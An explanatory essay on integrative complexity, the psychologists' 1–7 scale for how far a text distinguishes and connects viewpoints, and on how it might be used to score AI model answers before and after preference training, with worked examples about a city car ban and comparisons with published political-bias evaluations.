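# Integrative complexity in AI model answers, and how preference training affects it

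## What integrative complexity is, and why apply it to AI answers

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 that psychologists give to writing or speech. It measures how well the text distinguishes different viewpoints or dimensions of an issue and connects them. Researchers developed it for human authors and have applied it to political speeches, diplomatic messages, private letters and court judgments. Language models now answer many of the contested questions that these texts deal with, which raises the question of what the score would measure in their answers.

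Two answers to the question "Should a city ban cars from its centre?" might both favour a ban. One reads: "Yes. Car exhaust makes people ill, and a city has a duty to protect its residents, so no cars should be allowed in the centre." The other reads: "Yes. A ban will clean the air for everyone in the centre, but it will make the centre harder to reach for people who cannot walk far. How much harder depends on the buses, so the city should pay for better buses first and then accept any loss of access that remains."

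The shorter answer considers only health, while the longer one considers both clean air and access and explains how they affect each other. Differentiation means recognising at least two distinct viewpoints or dimensions, and integration means stating how they relate. *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) adds that differentiation requires the writer to treat at least two of the alternatives as legitimate. Someone who mentions the motorists' objections only to call them nonsense has not differentiated. As signs of integration, the paper lists trade-offs, a synthesis of the alternatives, and a wider framework that gives each its place. The longer answer has a trade-off, giving up some access for cleaner air, and an interaction, since the loss of access depends on the buses.

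*Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) describes differentiation as a necessary but not sufficient condition for integration. A writer needs at least two things in view before connecting them, but can recognise both without doing so, as in "Some residents want cleaner air, and others need to drive to the shops." In its practice materials for scorers, the University of British Columbia (UBC) also warns against counting several reasons for one opinion as several opinions. An answer that objects to cars because of their exhaust would not score higher merely because its author added noise and road deaths.

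### From a trait of persons to a property of texts

The idea began as a theory of personality. Harvey, Hunt and Schroder published conceptual systems theory in 1961, drawing on George Kelly's earlier account of the personal categories people use to interpret the world. They proposed that children normally develop through four levels of functioning, from concrete to abstract, but can stop at any of them. According to *Conceptual Systems Theory and Teaching* (Fedigan, 1973), teachers at the lowest level regarded authority as the highest good and expected a question to have one answer, while those at the highest level regarded knowledge as tentative and could consider a situation from other points of view. Harvey placed 55 percent of practising teachers at the lowest level and 4 percent at the highest. These descriptions mix how people think with what they believe, especially about authority,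 and later versions of the theory tried to separate the two.

Schroder, Driver and Streufert took a large step in that direction in 1967 by replacing the four stages with a continuum and measuring a person's place on it with the Paragraph Completion Test. Respondents received the opening of a sentence, such as "Rules..." or "When I am criticized...", and typically had a minute or two to complete it and write more on the subject. A trained coder then scored each paragraph from 1 to 7. The researchers still regarded complexity as a stable trait. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, compares the trait to intelligence: it limits how complex a person's thinking can become, while circumstances such as information overload affect how complex it is at a given time.

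The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock made those circumstances their main subject. In 1976 Suedfeld and a colleague, Rank, applied the seven-point scale to archival documents, which had not been written for a psychological test. *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored government leaders' messages and found significantly lower complexity in crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 but rose in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. One person's scores could also vary widely. Suedfeld and colleagues reported in a 2003 chapter that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 at Antietam but 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as his army weakened, and that his complexity recovered as soon as he decided to surrender.

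Integrative complexity depends on the topic as well as the situation. In a 1986 laboratory study, Tetlock asked people whether they would pay higher taxes for various purposes. Moderate liberals gave their most complex answers about taxes to help the poor, and moderate conservatives gave theirs about taxes for national defence. In both cases, the question set the group's own prosperity against something else it valued highly.

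Researchers now usually use "conceptual complexity" for the stable trait and "integrative complexity" for the level that someone shows in a given situation. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than thirty years of political research, describes integrative complexity as the "state counterpart" of the trait. Calling the score a property of texts is therefore a slight simplification, because researchers score a text to infer a person's state. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019), a computer science paper, includes this inference in its definition of the score as a measure of how far a person has engaged in two cognitive processes. Readers easily overlook the inference when the author is human, but it is probably the hardest part of the subject when the author is a language model.

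### Structure and content

The score is meant to measure the structure of thought regardless of its content. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, gives the example of Karl Marx and Adam Smith, who built highly complex arguments for opposite economic systems. The two answers about cars reach the same verdict at different levels of complexity, and an opponent of the ban could also write at either level. This is much of the score's appeal for studying AI answers to disputed questions, because a researcher can compare two answers without first deciding whether the ban is a good idea.

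Psychologists define the score by a statement's structure, not its content, but the two can be correlated in practice. Tetlock's study used confidential interviews with 89 members of the House of Commons and scored ten paragraph-length statements from each. Moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives, with extreme socialists and extreme conservatives lowest. Tetlock attributes the pattern to conflict between values. Moderate socialists gave freedom and equality roughly equal weight and kept having to reconcile them, whereas a person who ranks one value far above the other can settle most questions by appealing to it. A similar effect could complicate research on models, because if training moved a model towards centrist positions, its average score might rise for that reason alone.

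Scorers also cannot identify the structure of a passage without understanding its content. The official manual lists some phrases as possible signs, such as "absolutely" for a low score and "on the other hand" for differentiation, but none as necessary or sufficient. In their 1992 chapter, Suedfeld and colleagues concede that a scorer's reaction to the opinions in a passage may influence the score, and they recommend analysing content and complexity together to check whether it does.

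A high score also does not mean that the reasoning is good. In the 1850s, abolitionists argued more simply than the moderates who wanted to preserve the Union. Neville Chamberlain's policy towards Nazi Germany, which balanced deterrence with reassurance, was more complex than Winston Churchill's. Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993) argue in *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* that more complexity is not always better, because complex thinkers can be indecisive and irrelevant information misleads them more easily. Whether complex reasoning tends to be more accurate is a separate empirical question. Researchers have studied it in forecasters' written reasons, most recently in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026).

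### How developers make an assistant

An AI assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It takes the opening of a document and produces a likely continuation. If the opening is the question about cars, the model might answer it, but it might equally produce a list of similar questions or an angry letter to a local newspaper, because all of these follow such a question somewhere in its training data.

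Developers then train the base model on example answers written by people or by another model. This makes the model more likely to produce similar text, so it will usually respond to a question with an answer roughly like the examples.

Preference training comes next, and it uses comparisons instead of examples. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and a rater, who may be a person or a model standing in for people, picks the better one. Developers commonly use these choices in one of two ways.

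In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's number for an answer. Equal numbers give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. The assistant then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it was before this stage, since a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike anything in its training.

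Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model, and the comparison serves much the same purpose as the penalty in RLHF.

Either way, the basic data are choices between whole answers, usually without reasons. A rater who picks the longer answer about cars may have valued the trade-off, liked the extra length, or felt that "Yes, but at a cost" sounded thoughtful. Training can strengthen any feature that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, including length and a thoughtful tone as well as actual trade-offs.

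### Three questions about a score

Suppose a trained scorer gives a model's answer a 5. We can accept that the score describes the text and still be quite unsure whether it is also evidence about the process that produced the text. If the score was lower before preference training, we can also be unsure whether the training changed the text, the process or both.

The text of AI answers seems scorable in principle. UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* describes the measure as applicable to almost any verbal material. Scorers of archival documents normally work with the author's identity removed, so they could score the two answers about cars without knowing who or what wrote them. However, purely descriptive accounts can't be scored, because the writer has to evaluate something. A model may well answer a contested question with a neutral summary of the debate, and a scorer would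 then have to decide whether the summary evaluates anything.

The question about process is much harder, and it was already hard when the writers were people. Most research in the field assumes that the complexity of someone's writing roughly matches the complexity of their thinking. The rival explanation is impression management. A leader may simplify a statement to signal firmness, or elaborate it to look reasonable. If impression management were the full explanation, private papers should lack the changes in complexity that public statements show before a war. Suedfeld and colleagues (2003) count two studies that found such a difference between public and private documents and three that did not. They also cite drops in complexity among students exposed to noise and students approaching an examination, who had little reason to project an image. They conclude that the score reflects both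 thought and social influence, which seems a fair reading of mixed results.

Little of this evidence applies to language models, because it concerns human stress and correspondence. The closest equivalent to private papers is the intermediate reasoning that many models write before answering. But training can shape that text too, and the 2003 chapter questions whether diaries are private when eminent authors expect them to be published.

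Researchers score politicians' ghostwritten speeches for integrative complexity on the grounds that the politician chooses the writers, guides them and edits the result. One study of Canadian prime ministers found no difference in complexity between prepared and spontaneous speeches. An AI assistant's answer has no such person behind it. The people who wrote the training data, the people who wrote the example answers and the raters all influence it, so it is not obvious whose thinking a score of 5 would describe.

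One line of research on people gives some reason to expect preference training to raise integrative complexity scores. Students' writing was more complex when they expected to discuss their ideas with another student whose opinions they did not know. Preference training is somewhat similar because it rewards answers that satisfy raters who may disagree with one another. In the same line of research, accountability also led people to pass decisions on to others, procrastinate and pay more attention to irrelevant information. The parallel is only suggestive, since the students anticipated an audience, whereas training changes a model's parameters.

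Scores from before and after preference training are also hard to compare. A base model that continues the question as an angry letter will score low, more because of the kind of document it wrote than because it can't weigh air quality against access. Even a fair comparison could overstate or understate how much training improved a model's reasoning. Training might teach a model to write a sentence about trade-offs that plays no part in how it reaches a verdict. It might also make a model better at finding trade-offs but teach it to leave them out, if raters reward short, firm answers.

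For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. A fall in the complexity of leaders' statements may be a warning sign of war whether the leaders are thinking more simply or only talking tough. A resident who reads the longer answer learns about the buses however the model came to write it. But if the city relied on the same model to decide on the ban, it would need to know whether the state of the buses affected the verdict.

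## How a trained person scores a passage from 1 to 7

Researchers who score texts by hand follow the rules in Baker-Brown and colleagues' *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992). Peter Suedfeld's laboratory has added practice passages with official scores, and the University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* explain the scores of 80 of them. The explanations are often more useful than the rules because they describe the errors learners make and a few cases that experienced scorers never settled.

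### Choosing what to score

The scorer first decides how much text gets a single score. The manual's unit is a stretch of writing about one idea, usually a paragraph. The scorer can split a long paragraph that covers two ideas, or join several short ones that share an idea.

The manual extract that Suedfeld and colleagues printed in 2003 excludes quotations, proverbs and ironic remarks from scoring, presumably because they don't directly show how the writer thinks. A description can be scored if it contains a little evaluation. One practice passage is nearly all description but gets a 1 rather than no score, because the writer uses the words "admirable" and "charmingly sung".

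One published example suggests that scorers can also score the neutral summaries that AI models often write. Kannan Ambili (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Integrative Complexity Using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing*, reprints four illustrative passages about abortion. One passage, which has a score of 3, reports that many people see abortion as a civil liberty and that others see it as infanticide, but gives no verdict. If this is a fair guide, a summary of a debate can be scored as long as it reports people's evaluations and not just events. The passages come from a 1997 methods article rather than UBC's official set, so other scorers may be stricter.

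In archival research, the researcher lists every scorable paragraph for each data point, such as one politician in one period, then draws at least five at random and averages their scores. The manual was therefore not meant to characterise a person from one paragraph.

### The seven levels

The manual defines levels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and treats 2, 4 and 6 as transitional. A passage gets a transitional score when the writer implies, but does not state, what the next level requires.

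| Score | Differentiation | Integration | What the scorer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | One view or dimension, without exceptions |
| 2 | Implied | None | A qualification, or a hint that other views exist |
| 3 | Stated | None | At least two distinct views or dimensions, side by side |
| 4 | Stated | Implied | A hint at how they affect each other |
| 5 | Stated | Stated | A trade-off, an interaction or another explicit connection |
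| 6 | High | Between 5 and 7 | Connections under a general principle that the writer only sketches |
| 7 | High | High | A general principle that explains the specific connections and may show their limits |

At the low end of the scale, much of the difficulty is in telling two views from one elaborated view. A passage that describes one way of doing an important job and adds "among other things" scores 2, because the phrase shows that the writer is aware of other ways but doesn't name any. Learners sometimes see differentiation in a passage about an incident that was serious and then became more serious. Its official score is 1, because the writer makes the same judgment twice, more strongly the second time. Rejecting one explanation in order to assert another doesn't count as differentiation either.

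A small distinction can nevertheless be enough for a 3. One practice passage reads like a perfect 1 until its last sentence, with statements such as "It is hopeless to change it." It gets a 3 because the writer describes the situation as both "hopeless" and "highly explosive", which the laboratory counts as two different opinions of it. A 3 is therefore poor evidence that a writer has considered opponents' views fairly. Even a paragraph with a dozen distinctions stays at 3 unless the writer connects them.

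Whether a passage scores 4 or 5 depends on how explicitly the writer makes the connection. One passage lists similarities between Canada and the United States and concludes "We stand together." It scores 4 because the writer never explains what standing together involves or how the similarities interact. Another passage scores 5 because the writer describes their parents' contrasting personalities and presents their own character as a product of both.

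Scorers also look for a connection beyond simple cause and effect. They accept mutual influence, a goal that two policies share, a conflict between values, or an explanation of why reasonable people see the same event differently. The level 5 passage on abortion contains the last kind, an explanation that people's views depend on when they consider the developing organism a human being.

A passage about "international peace and security" gets a 6 because the writer places several points within one general scheme but leaves part of the scheme unstated. Of the 80 explained passages, 54 have an official score of 3 or lower, two have a 6 and none has a 7. In their 1992 chapter, Suedfeld and colleagues report that most scores on the Paragraph Completion Test fell between 1 and 2, so an average of 3 is quite high by that standard.

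### Two ways to reach the same score

*Two ways to be complex and why they matter* (2008) distinguishes two forms of complexity within the same scale. Dialectical complexity comes from setting opposed viewpoints against each other, as in the abortion passage at level 5. Elaborative complexity comes from developing several distinct supports for one viewpoint. The manual's example of a 5 is elaborative. Its speaker mentions no opponent and argues that action on global warming would be good for both jobs and the environment, and would lay the foundation for a cleaner and more dynamic economy.

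Elaborative complexity fits awkwardly with the rule that several reasons for one opinion do not count as several opinions. Practice passage 18 in the first set, written by someone enjoying a stay on an island, illustrates the rule. Learners often treat the writer's remarks about the island as different opinions of it. The laboratory treats them as reasons for the single opinion "It is very pleasant here" and gives the passage a 2 because of a qualification elsewhere in it.

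A diplomat's explanation of a vote gets a 4. The diplomat calls a resolution moderate, describes its terms as reasonable and objective, and notes that it puts recent events in the context of earlier provocations. These points all support one conclusion, that "we could not vote against it", but UBC explains that they are distinct attributes of the resolution and together guide the decision. Another passage that looks like a list also gets a 4, because each item is "elaborated and distinct enough" to count separately.

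A scorer therefore has to judge whether each reason adds a new dimension or only more weight. The examples help, but they do not give a rule for deciding new cases. *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues* (Tetlock, Metz and colleagues, 2014) lists the dialectical and elaborative types among the concepts that still need sharper definitions. The lack of a rule matters a lot for AI answers because models often list reasons with a sentence of explanation for each.

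Researchers can also score the two forms separately. *Automated Integrative Complexity*, a University of Montana page by the developers of the scoring program AutoIC, describes them as sub-constructs of integrative complexity.

### Five answers about the car ban

The following responses all answer the question "Should a city ban cars from its centre?" The author scored them using the manual, and no qualified scorer has checked the scores.

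> Yes. Cars pollute the air, keep people awake and kill pedestrians. There is no good reason to let them into the centre.

This scores 1. It gives three reasons, but they all support one judgment, and the last sentence dismisses every objection in advance.

> A ban is usually the right choice, because streets without cars are safer and more pleasant. There may be some cities where it would not work so well.

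This scores 2. "Usually" and "some cities" leave room for another view, but the writer doesn't explain what would make those cities different.

> **Arguments for a ban**
> - The air becomes cleaner.
> - The streets become quieter.
> - Fewer people die or suffer injuries in collisions.
> - Cafés and markets can use the space that parked cars occupy.
> - Children can walk to school by themselves.
> - The city emits less carbon dioxide.
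>
> **Arguments against a ban**
> - People who cannot walk far find the centre harder to reach.
> - Businesses have more trouble organising deliveries.
> - Some shops lose customers who come by car.
> - Traffic moves into neighbouring districts.
> - Night workers may have no bus home.
> - The city has to pay for enforcement.
>
> Supporters and opponents both make important points.

This answer scores 3. It clearly differentiates, because it presents two legitimate sides. But none of its twelve arguments affects another, and it ends by noting only that both sides have arguments. Six more bullets would leave the score at 3. Changing only the last line, to something like "The city must strike a balance between these concerns," might persuade some scorers to give a 4, because it hints at a trade-off.

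> Banning cars from the centre would give residents cleaner air, but it would shut out people who cannot walk from a bus stop. The more drivers the city exempts for their sake, the more exhaust residents breathe. I would exempt only disabled drivers, because losing all access to the centre is worse than breathing a little exhaust.

This three-sentence answer scores 5. It treats both concerns as legitimate, states in the second sentence how they conflict, and in the third accepts some loss of clean air to preserve access. To reach 7, it would need a general principle that explains several such judgments. The principle could be that a city can take away a convenience but not a necessity. That would explain why the city should exempt disabled drivers but not shoppers, and why the same ban would be unfair in a city without buses.

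> The cars should be banned, for the sake of both the shops and the air. Cleaner air encourages people to walk and stay longer, so the shops get more customers. Busier shops then attract people by train who would otherwise have driven to an out-of-town shopping centre, which cuts exhaust further.

This passage also scores 5, by the elaborative route. The writer explains how air quality and trade reinforce each other but never mentions a resident who would lose from the ban. A reader who wanted the case against a ban would learn more from the bulleted list, even though it scores two points lower. If preference training raised a model's average score from 3 to 5, we couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model had become better at weighing objections or at arguing for one side.

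### Training, and how far scorers agree

Learning to score used to require a workshop of several days to two weeks, with group discussion of difficult cases. The University of British Columbia's *Welcome to the Complexity Materials Download Page* offers a self-training course. Learners read the 1992 chapter and the manual, then work through eight sets of practice paragraphs, with written explanations for the first five. According to the university's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!*, they should check their answers after each set and may practise in groups, but must take the qualifying test alone. In 2003 Suedfeld and colleagues knew of several people who had qualified using the manual, but thought it was too early to conclude that the manual could replace a workshop.

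The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Scoring Test* has 30 passages, including private letters, news reports, student self-descriptions and a speech on nuclear deterrence. Candidates pass if their scores reach a reliability of at least .85 with the recorded scores, and research teams apply the same standard to pairs of scorers. Some teams use a lower threshold, and Kannan Ambili gives .80 as the accepted criterion.

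In their 1992 chapter, Suedfeld and colleagues accept either 85 percent agreement with an expert or a correlation of .85, but these are different standards. A scorer who rates every passage exactly one point higher than the expert has a correlation of 1 with the expert but never gives the same score. This error would do little harm if the same scorer judged every text in a study. But if one scorer rated a model's answers from before preference training and another rated those from after it, a difference between the scorers could look like an effect of the training. Mixing the two sets and hiding their origin, as archival researchers do, prevents this.

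Scorers can reach the standard outside the training materials. Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026), in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, use 2,344 English-language comments from news sites, Facebook and Twitter that trained teams had scored. The teams' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between .85 and .88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

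Scorers who reach this level of agreement can still dispute individual passages. The best-known example in the guidelines is probably number 19 in the first set. Its writer complains that admirers of the poet Alfred Tennyson "haunt one at all seasons", and recalls that Mrs Browning used to say similar things about her own poetry. Some experts see two distinct views in the passage, and some of those also see an implied connection between them, which would make it a 4. The official score is 2. The laboratory considers the differentiation too unclear, and adds that the supposed connection runs in only one direction, because the admirers have affected the writer's opinion but it has not affected them.

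Two other passages each have two official scores. In one, an impulsive writer describes a cautious older brother who learns from the writer's adventures, and the two "live in each other's lives vicariously". Scorers disagree about whether this states the connection or only implies it, so both 4 and 5 are acceptable. The other passage credits medical advances and fast, mobile surgical units with saving soldiers' lives. It was scored 3 for years, until participants in a May 2000 workshop decided that its last sentence hinted at a larger scheme and allowed a 4 as well.

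Two split scores in 80 may be a poor estimate of how often scorers disagree, because the laboratory chose problematic passages for practice but also discussed them until it could publish an official answer. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* may give a better indication of the uncertainty in ordinary work. It reports that the manual allows two scorers to differ by up to 2 points on a passage, which is the full difference between the bulleted list about cars and the three-sentence answer. One person's score for one AI answer is therefore weak evidence, and a study needs many answers and more than one scorer.

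Scores also vary with the topic. Suedfeld and colleagues report correlations in the .80s and .90s when people complete the Paragraph Completion Test twice on topics from the same domain, but only in the .40s to .70s across domains. Comparing two models would therefore require giving both the same questions.

### Whether to average the scores

Robertson, Aiello and Quercia argue in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* that the seven scores are ordered categories. A 4 is higher than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3. The steps also differ in kind, since moving from 2 to 3 requires clearer differentiation and moving from 3 to 4 requires the first sign of integration. Robertson and colleagues add that the manual does not provide for scores between whole numbers.

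That last point is right about a single passage, but the manual also tells researchers to average the scores of five or more passages, which routinely produces fractions. Averaging has some theoretical support, since a score could roughly measure a position on the continuum that Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed. When human scorers disagreed, Robertson and colleagues themselves averaged the scores, then rounded the result to a whole number.

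The two positions are partly compatible. Complexity may vary continuously while the scale records it only in ordered steps of unknown size, as exam grades do with knowledge. But *Introduction to Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, summarises a 2018 demonstration by Liddell and Kruschke that treating the steps as equal when analysing ordinal ratings can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse their direction. Averaging several ratings together does not solve the problem.

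An invented example shows how a reversal could happen. Suppose that four answers from a model all score 3 before preference training, and score 2, 2, 2 and 5 after it. The average falls from 3 to 2.75. Now suppose that the step from 3 to 4 is three times as large as each of the others, because connecting ideas is much harder than listing them. The 5 then counts as 7, the later average becomes 3.25, and training appears to have raised complexity. We cannot tell from the scores alone which spacing is correct.

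The share of answers that reach each level doesn't depend on the spacing. In the example, the share scoring at least 3 falls from 100 to 25 percent, while the share scoring at least 5 rises from zero to 25 percent. The model differentiates less often but has begun to integrate, and no single average could show both changes. If the share at or above every level had stayed the same or risen, the average could not have fallen under any spacing, and reporting it would be harmless. Researchers can also use ordinal regression, which estimates the cut-off points between levels from the data instead of assuming they are evenly spaced.

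I would not discard decades of research just because it reports averages. When leaders' messages become much simpler before a war, the direction of the change probably holds under any sensible spacing of the scores. Small differences between two versions of a model are more likely to depend on that spacing, especially if some answers move down from 3 to 2 while others move up from 3 to 5.

### Scoring a 600-word answer

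Scorers train on short passages. Robertson and colleagues counted an average of 57.5 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per passage in the official practice set and 72.7 in the first qualifying test. A few passages in UBC's second test run to more than 200 words. A typical long answer from an AI assistant is far longer than most of the passages a scorer has qualified on, and its score can change considerably depending on how much text is scored as one unit.

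Take an invented answer of 600 words about the car ban, scored in the same unofficial way as the five shorter ones.

| Paragraph | Words | Content | Score by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | A description of how city bans work | Unscorable |
| 2 | 130 | A ban would bring cleaner air | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | People who cannot walk far would lose access | 1 |
| 4 | 130 | How much access they would lose depends on the buses | 2 |
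| 5 | 100 | The city should improve the buses, then ban cars; its goals should be clean air and easy access | 3 |
| 6 | 40 | An offer to describe some cities' schemes | Unscorable |

The four scorable paragraphs average 1.75, and the highest score is 3. A scorer who treats the whole answer as one unit could reasonably give it a 5, because it has connections between paragraphs that paragraph scores miss. Clean air, discussed in the second paragraph, conflicts with access, discussed in the third. The fourth paragraph states what determines the size of that conflict, and the fifth proposes an order of action that would reduce it.

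The manual does not clearly settle which figure is right. It allows a scorer to join short paragraphs that share one idea. A scorer could argue that all six paragraphs share the idea of a car ban, or that clean air, access and buses are separate ideas. Kannan Ambili writes that researchers can score either paragraphs or whole documents, and that they typically score paragraphs.

Scoring by paragraph is closest to the manual's sampling method, but this answer has fewer than the minimum of five scorable paragraphs. A researcher would have to pool paragraphs from many answers and treat the average as the model's score on a set of questions, as archival studies do for a politician in a given period. The average would also depend on formatting. If preference training taught a model to split the same reasoning into shorter paragraphs or bullets, its average could fall although the reasoning hadn't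 changed.

Scoring an answer by its best paragraph favours long answers. If each paragraph independently had a 10 percent chance of reaching 5, a six-paragraph answer would have a 47 percent chance of containing at least one that did. This method might suit a study of what a model can write, but it would be a poor guide to the typical quality of what a user reads.

Scoring the whole answer seems most sensible for studying what it offers a reader, since people read the paragraphs together. Scorers would first need to show that they can agree on texts that long, because the usual test doesn't establish this. A researcher could avoid the problem by asking every model for a single paragraph, much as the Paragraph Completion Test did with people, but would then be studying answers that many users never see. Researchers should choose the unit before they see the scores and use the same one for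 answers from before and after training.

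## How complexity differs from length, hedging, balance and coverage

Length, caution and fairness to every side can make an answer seem thoughtful. These qualities often accompany integrative complexity, but none is necessary or sufficient for a high score. AI companies and researchers already measure several of them in models, and readers could easily mistake the results for evidence about complexity. The scores of the invented answers are again unofficial.

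### Length and difficult sentences

Both of these answers support a ban on cars in a city centre.

> Yes. Cars poison the air. Every morning thousands of engines fill the streets with fumes, and every evening they do it again. The fumes get into homes, schools and hospitals. Residents breathe them in their sleep, and children breathe them on the way to school. A city that cares about its people would not let this go on for another year.

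> A ban would clean the air but cut some people off from the centre. Better buses would let more of those people get there, so the city should improve them first.

The longer answer scores 1 because all its details support one judgment about exhaust, while the shorter one scores 5 because it states how clean air conflicts with access and what would ease the conflict.

Longer answers are probably still more complex on average, since a writer needs some space to set out two views and connect them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports the view that longer conversational answers typically include a few different perspectives. If one model scores higher than another for complexity, that may be partly because it writes more.

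Difficult sentences are another poor guide. Castellón-Flores, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative and syntactic complexity’s role in decision-making under uncertainty*, associate high syntactic complexity with longer and more intricate sentences. A writer can use such a sentence to express a very simple view:

> Cars, which foul the air that everyone whose windows open onto the street has no choice but to breathe, are something that the city, if it takes its duties seriously, ought to ban.

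That scores 1. A child could read the next answer, which scores 5 because the writer weighs one group's loss against everyone else's gain:

> The air will get cleaner. Some people will find it harder to get in. A minibus could bring most of them. A few will still lose out, but everyone else's gain will be bigger, so the cars should be banned.

Castellón-Flores and colleagues also report an argument that automated scoring should take syntax into account, because subordinating conjunctions can link ideas. Syntax seems plausible as a statistical clue, but "because" can just as easily add a third reason for the same opinion, and the minibus answer connects its ideas without any subordinating conjunction.

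### Hedging and uncertainty

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. "It could perhaps be argued that a ban might be a fairly good idea, since exhaust tends to be somewhat harmful" contains six hedges but would probably score 1, because they all weaken the same judgment and none indicates what a different judgment would be. A hedge that implies exceptions, such as "usually", can raise a passage to 2, but more such hedges would not raise it to 3.

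A firm verdict can score much higher:

> I would ban cars by day and let delivery vans in at night. Residents need clean air and quiet, and shops need stock. Residents will lose some sleep because of the vans, but without deliveries the shops would close, and empty streets would hurt residents more than a few noisy vans.

This answer contains no hedges, and its recommendation to the city is clear. It scores 5 because the writer treats both needs as legitimate, states how they conflict and explains why one loss is worth accepting.

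Expressed uncertainty is more informative than hedging, because the writer tells the reader how much they doubt a claim, and sometimes why. But the statement "I am 70 percent sure that a ban is right, because the air measurements are only a year old" considers only air quality, so it would probably also score 1. The answer about delivery vans expresses no uncertainty. Uncertainty can add to integration when the writer explains how a doubt affects the relation between two views, for example by saying that clean air and access will conflict only if the buses turn out to be too small for the extra passengers.

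### Neutral answers and even-handed ones

A neutral answer favours no side. The easiest way to write one is to decline the question: "This is a political matter, so it would be wrong for me to take a side." A scorer might give that a 1, since it applies one rule without exceptions, or might find nothing in it to score. But neutrality is also compatible with a 5:

> People who care most about clean air and people who care most about access disagree mainly where the buses are poor. A ban can serve both groups where the buses are good, but elsewhere one group has to lose, and the residents should decide which.

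A common way to measure neutrality is to classify the position each text takes. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of six models before that year's Swedish election. The researchers gave the models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, then classified about 148,000 texts as neutral, positive or negative. GPT wrote mostly neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. This classification would not detect integration, because it would count both the refusal and the answer about buses as neutral.

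An answer can also favour one side without giving a verdict. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked ChatGPT about the midterm elections from their own accounts. Two AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Yet when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of a user, its answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards that user's party. The analysis is preliminary, but the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

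Political even-handedness means treating comparable requests from opposing sides equally well, so it is a property of a pair of answers. Suppose one user asks for an argument for the ban and another asks for an argument against it. A model that answers "Cars poison the air, so ban them" and "A ban would ruin the shops, so reject it" is even-handed, though both answers score 1 for complexity. If it gave the supporter the answer about delivery vans and the opponent a single dismissive sentence, the pair would average 3 but would not be even-handed.

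Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 such pairs of requests on 150 topics. A model grader checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The gain came from more equal treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for attempts to persuade the user, neither of which has much to do with integration.

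Graders can also confuse neutrality with even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to grade a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Anthropic's separate measure of "opposing perspectives" comes closer to differentiation. The grader checks whether an answer contains qualifications, including "however" and "although" statements, and whether it presents opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent, Grok 4 in 34 percent and Llama 4 in 31 percent. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Sonnet 4.5, although it was far less even-handed.

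Even this measure would not detect integration. "Cars foul the air, although some people disagree" might well pass, but it would score only about 2 for integrative complexity. The previous section's answer about clean air and busy shops reinforcing each other scores 5, but would probably fail because it mentions no opponent.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has a different scoring rule. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model grader gives each answer a bias score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults:

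- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30 percent less bias in the GPT-5 models than in its earlier ones.

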